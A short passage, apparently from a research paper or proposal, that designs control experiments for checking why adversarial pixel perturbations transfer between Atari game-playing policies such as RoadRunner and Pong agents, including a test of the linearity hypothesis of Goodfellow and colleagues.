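Each direction would need a control with the same pixel changes in random positions. If the games share useful features, the real RoadRunner policies should produce harmful directions and the network trained on random labels should not. If image statistics or architecture are enough to produce harmful directions, the random labels should make little difference. In that case, if the harm disappeared with the different architecture, that would suggest the original architecture caused it, while harm that remained would suggest the image statistics did.

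The linear model provides a direct test of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis. If the Pong agent resembles a linear classifier, an attack direction taken from the linear model should harm it about as much as one taken from a second Pong agent. For every source of attack directions, one should also compare the actual change in the lead of the agent's best action with the change predicted from the agent's slopes. If the two match, small changes add up linearly, whatever the reason the models share the direction. If they don't, the attack transfers for some other reason, even if it lowers the return.
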